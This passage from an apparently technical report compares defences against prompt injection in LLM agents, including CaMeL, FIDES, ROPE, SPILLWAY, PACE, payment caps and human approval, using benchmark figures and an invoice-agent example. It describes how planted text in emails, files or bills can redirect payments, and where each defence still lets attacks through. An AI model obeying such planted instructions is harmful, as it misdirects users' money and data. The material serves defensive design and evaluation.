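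*L3M* (2026) quantifies the remaining exposure. If the reader must answer with one of three preset words, a web page has at most log₂ 3, or about 1.6, bits of influence over the acting agent per call, assuming that the call's timing and failures reveal nothing more and that the agent never opens the page itself. An invoice amount of up to 100,000 euros, to the cent, has about ten million possible values and so allows about 23 bits, which is enough for an outsider to choose a false amount but not to write a sentence.

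The main failure still possible under this design is a false value. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues describe an agent that searches files for invoices and emails them to the accounting department. A separate model reads each file and answers only whether it is an invoice. At worst, a hostile file is wrongly classified as an invoice, which its author could also achieve by writing a fake invoice. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) formally reaches a similar conclusion, that an injection cannot add calls to a fixed plan but can falsify an answer that the plan then uses.

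The invoice agent would need 120 extra model calls, one for each email and web page, but these calls are short and can run in parallel. The total bill might also fall. If each email and page shrank from 500 tokens to 50 tokens of fields, the acting model would reread about 14 million tokens per run instead of 22 million, and the extra calls would take in only 60,000. The greater drawback is lost information. A line in an email such as "this replaces last week's invoice" has no effect unless somebody created a field for replacements.

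### Rules in code on where data may go

A harness can also restrict the sequence of calls. *Architecting Resilient LLM Agents* (2025) recommends that the model write its whole plan before it reads any outside data. If a user asks an agent to send today's schedule to the boss, the plan is to read the calendar and then email a fixed address. A hostile calendar entry can alter the text of the email but can't change the recipient or add another call.

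CaMeL, the best-known design of this kind, comes from researchers at Google and ETH Zurich. The model writes the plan as a program, and an interpreter runs it while tracking where each value came from. CaMeL did well on AgentDojo, where the agent can plan most tasks in advance. *DRIFT* (2025) reports that CaMeL completed no AgentDyn tasks, because it struggles with open-ended work.

FIDES, the design by Costa and colleagues, labels data instead of fixing the plan in advance. The context counts as trusted only if everything in it is trusted, and code blocks consequential calls from an untrusted context. To keep the context trusted, FIDES hides untrusted text in variables. If a user asks it to schedule any meeting requested by email, a quarantined model reads the email and answers yes or no to whether it requests a meeting. The planner sees only that answer, then passes the details to the calendar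 without reading them.

With these rules switched on, none of the AgentDojo injections succeeded, partly because Costa and colleagues labelled as untrusted exactly the fields that the benchmark's attacks use. Operators don't have a list of attacks to work from, so they have to decide for themselves which fields an attacker could reach. The rules also reduced the number of tasks completed. Without attacks, an ordinary agent completed an average of 84% of tasks across the benchmark's four settings. Adding the rules to that agent reduced completion to 42%, while FIDES reached 50%. A stronger reasoning model narrowed the gap.

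#### Checking the source of each argument

Later designs let the agent change its plan, but they check the values that could do harm. *ROPE* (Ma, Xiao and colleagues, 2026) gives each sensitive argument, such as a payee, a rule on which sources may supply its value. A separate model that reads only the user's request and other trusted information adjusts the rules. Ordinary code then checks whether the value appears in an accepted source, such as the request itself, a message from a sender the user named, or the user's protected records.

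On AgentDyn, ROPE reduced the attack success rate against GPT-4o-mini from 49.6% to 0.3%, but the task completion rate without attacks also fell, from 46.7% to 36.7%. Attacks that spread their goal over several steps succeeded 71% of the time against the undefended agent and never against ROPE. Spreading out an attack changes what the agent reads and when, but the attacker's account number, for example, still comes from a source that ROPE doesn't accept.

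One failure in these tests closely resembles the invoice agent's job. A user asked the agent to fetch an electricity bill and pay it, but the payee's account number appeared only in the bill. ROPE blocked the payment because it couldn't distinguish the real number from one planted by an attacker. ROPE blocked a call in 96 of the failed attack-free runs, and 83 of those had this general cause.

Ma and colleagues traced all 51 cases in which the standard attack succeeded against ROPE. In 23, the harm was in the agent's reply to its user, which ROPE doesn't check. In 21, it was in content sent to a legitimate recipient, such as a bad link in a message to a colleague. In the other seven, the user had left a sensitive value to be filled in from outside text. ROPE also needs a capable model to set the rules. With cheaper models, the attack success rate rose as high as 5.8%. When the harness allowed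 those models only to tighten the default rules, no attacks succeeded, but task completion fell to between 15% and 18%.

*SPILLWAY* (Lim, Chang and Lee, 2026) instead uses the structure of tool responses. An email's sender has its own field, while a planted instruction is usually in the body. SPILLWAY generally accepts a destination only if it appears in the user's request or in an identity field like the sender's. It also removes text that looks like an instruction before the model reads it, and a small model may reconsider some refusals.

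The next table shows averages over three older or smaller models and AgentDojo's four settings. Lim and colleagues measured the overhead for one of those models on attack-free tasks, and the overhead ranges cover two of the settings. Progent has a model write permissions for each task, DRIFT checks calls against a plan that can change, and MELON reruns the agent without the user's request to see which calls the outside text would trigger on its own.

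| Defence | Attack success | Completion without attack | Completion under attack | Added model calls per task | Added seconds per task |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 30.5% | 54.0% | 41.7% | 0 | 0 |
| MELON | 9.4% | 52.6% | 31.4% | 3.3 to 5.3 | 4.9 to 7.9 |
| Progent | 3.1% | 43.7% | 37.1% | 5.9 to 8.7 | 1.6 to 2.3 |
| DRIFT | 1.6% | 46.0% | 45.3% | 9.6 to 9.9 | 9.9 to 10.5 |
| ROPE | 0.5% | 39.5% | 34.5% | Not given | Not given |
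| SPILLWAY | 0% | 52.2% | 47.4% | 0.2 to 0.4 | Under 0.5 |

ROPE is at a disadvantage here because the agent's own model set its rules. When a stronger model set them, ROPE came closer to SPILLWAY but still performed worse.

When an agent answers email, SPILLWAY's check can accept an attacker's address as a destination, because anyone who writes to the agent appears in the sender field. Lim and colleagues tried attacks from such a sender, and SPILLWAY stopped the only one that had worked on the undefended agent. An invoice agent that replied to emails would still need a list of known suppliers.

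#### PACE

PACE, the pre-call check by Li and colleagues, follows the recorded paths by which untrusted or private data could have influenced the call. It also compares the call's effects with the authority in the user's request, including its purpose, resources and budget. The table gives results for GPT-5.6 Luna under the most successful type of attack on AgentDojo and on the worst-affected group of tasks in AgentDyn.

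| Defence | AgentDojo attack success | AgentDojo completion | AgentDyn attack success | AgentDyn completion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 100% | 73.8% | 19.5% | 74.8% |
| CaMeL | 36.1% | 57.0% | 0% | 0% |
| Progent | 69.0% | 62.9% | 5.5% | 11.3% |
| DRIFT | Not given | Not given | 4.5% | 14.6% |
| PACE | 8.1% | 72.1% | 0% | 73.6% |

If these results hold elsewhere, PACE has largely solved the problem of lost ability, but a test on a smaller set of AgentDyn cases gives reason for caution. In that test, which used another model and examined PACE's parts separately, task completion fell from 66.7% to 33.3%. The path check alone stopped every attack, but no tasks were completed. The authority check alone left a 1.7% attack success rate and 36.7% completion, so it seems to provide most of PACE's benefit.

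The version of PACE in these tests can also restore a call that the path check blocked if the authority check approves it. This keeps the agent useful, but the formal guarantee about data paths no longer covers every call. Li and colleagues published no figures for the added delay.

ROPE, SPILLWAY and PACE each did best in tests run by their own developers. AgentDyn reports a near-zero success rate for attacks on CaMeL in AgentDojo, while PACE reports 36.1%. Three AgentDyn researchers also worked on ROPE. Buyers should therefore test a design on their own tasks before relying on these rankings.

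### Caps on calls and spending, and approval for the rest

Limits on calls, tokens and spending work for an agent as they do for a web service. They stop runaway loops and what Hashemi Natanzi and Tang call "denial-of-wallet attacks", which run up the victim's bill. They don't prevent harm done within the limit, and a limit that is too tight cuts off legitimate runs before they finish, as the cut-off test by Zhao and colleagues suggested.

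A cap on payments limits the loss even if every other defence fails. If the agent can make *k* payments of at most *c* each, under a total cap of *C*, then

loss ≤ min(*k* × *c*, *C*).

The total should cover a month instead of a run, or an attacker could simply wait for the next run.

Human approval suits calls that are hard to undo and rare enough for someone to examine properly. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues warn that tired reviewers may approve unsafe actions, as Anthropic's testers did. Source checks like ROPE's help select the calls worth reviewing, such as a payment to an account that appears only in the bill. The reviewer then has to confirm the account number elsewhere, for instance by phoning the supplier on a known number. This delays the payment, but the harness can set it aside and continue the rest of the run.

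### Judging the whole run

Calls that are each acceptable on their own can break a rule together. Lotfi and Karim describe a hospital agent that speeds up several discharges, each for a good reason, until the hospital no longer meets its overall requirement for observing patients. In another example, an agent managing a mobile network moves capacity away from emergency services in small steps that each pass their check. Neither example involves an attacker. An invoice agent could similarly approve three 4,000-euro invoices for a single purchase when the company requires a manager's signature above 10,000 euros.

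Private data can also leak through the agent's choice between permitted calls. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* analyses a program that takes one of two branches depending on a private note. An observer can infer the note from the branch the program takes, and labels that track data but not choices miss this leak.

The obvious remedy is to check each call against the run's history. FIDES partly does this, because its label for the context depends on everything the agent has read. A rule about total payments to one supplier is also easy to program, but someone has to think of it first.

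Writing down all the rules that matter is harder. Lotfi and Karim point out that programs that turn written standards into formal rules can't guarantee that the result is complete or faithful. Monitors that learn from past runs may miss a forbidden sequence they have never seen. Most agent benchmarks contain no written policy, so researchers have little to test such systems against. Refusing a call may also come too late. If the third of three payments is the one that breaks a rule, refusing it doesn't recover the first two.

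### The invoice agent, redesigned

The original invoice agent looks up the exchange rate 60 times. If all the invoices have the same currency and date, one lookup is enough, and the total falls from 300 calls to 60 × 4 + 1 = 241. Each additional combination of currency and date adds one call. At one uncorrected error per thousand calls, the chance of at least one error in a run falls from 26% to 21%. A wrong rate would now make all 60 entries wrong, but checking it against a second source takes one more call instead of the original design's 60.

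A reader model with no tools handles each email and web page separately. It returns the supplier's number, the order number, the amount, the currency and the date, and ordinary code checks each field. The harness removes comments from order records because staff may have pasted a supplier's text into the comments. It also fetches only web addresses in the company's supplier list. The acting model therefore reads no free text from outsiders, apart from the tool definitions that the company has reviewed and fixed.

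| | Original design | Revised design |
|---|---|---|
| Tool calls per run | 300 | 241 |
| Outsiders' free texts that reach the acting model | 120 | 0 |
| Pairs of such a text and a later entry | 3,660 | 0 |
| Extra calls to a reader model | 0 | 120 |

A fake invoice with a real order number and a plausible amount would still pass the format checks. Comparing the invoice with the order catches a wrong amount, and refusing to book an order twice catches a duplicate. Bank details come only from the company's own supplier records, so an email can't redirect a payment. If the entries trigger payments, caps of 5,000 euros per payment and 100,000 euros per month limit the loss even if an attacker gets past everything else.

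The redesigned agent can't handle a new supplier, a changed bank account or an invoice that needs explaining. If one invoice in ten involves one of these, an employee has to handle six a month. The acting model has almost nothing to decide about the other 54, so a programmer could replace it with a fixed sequence of calls and keep a model only to read the emails and web pages.
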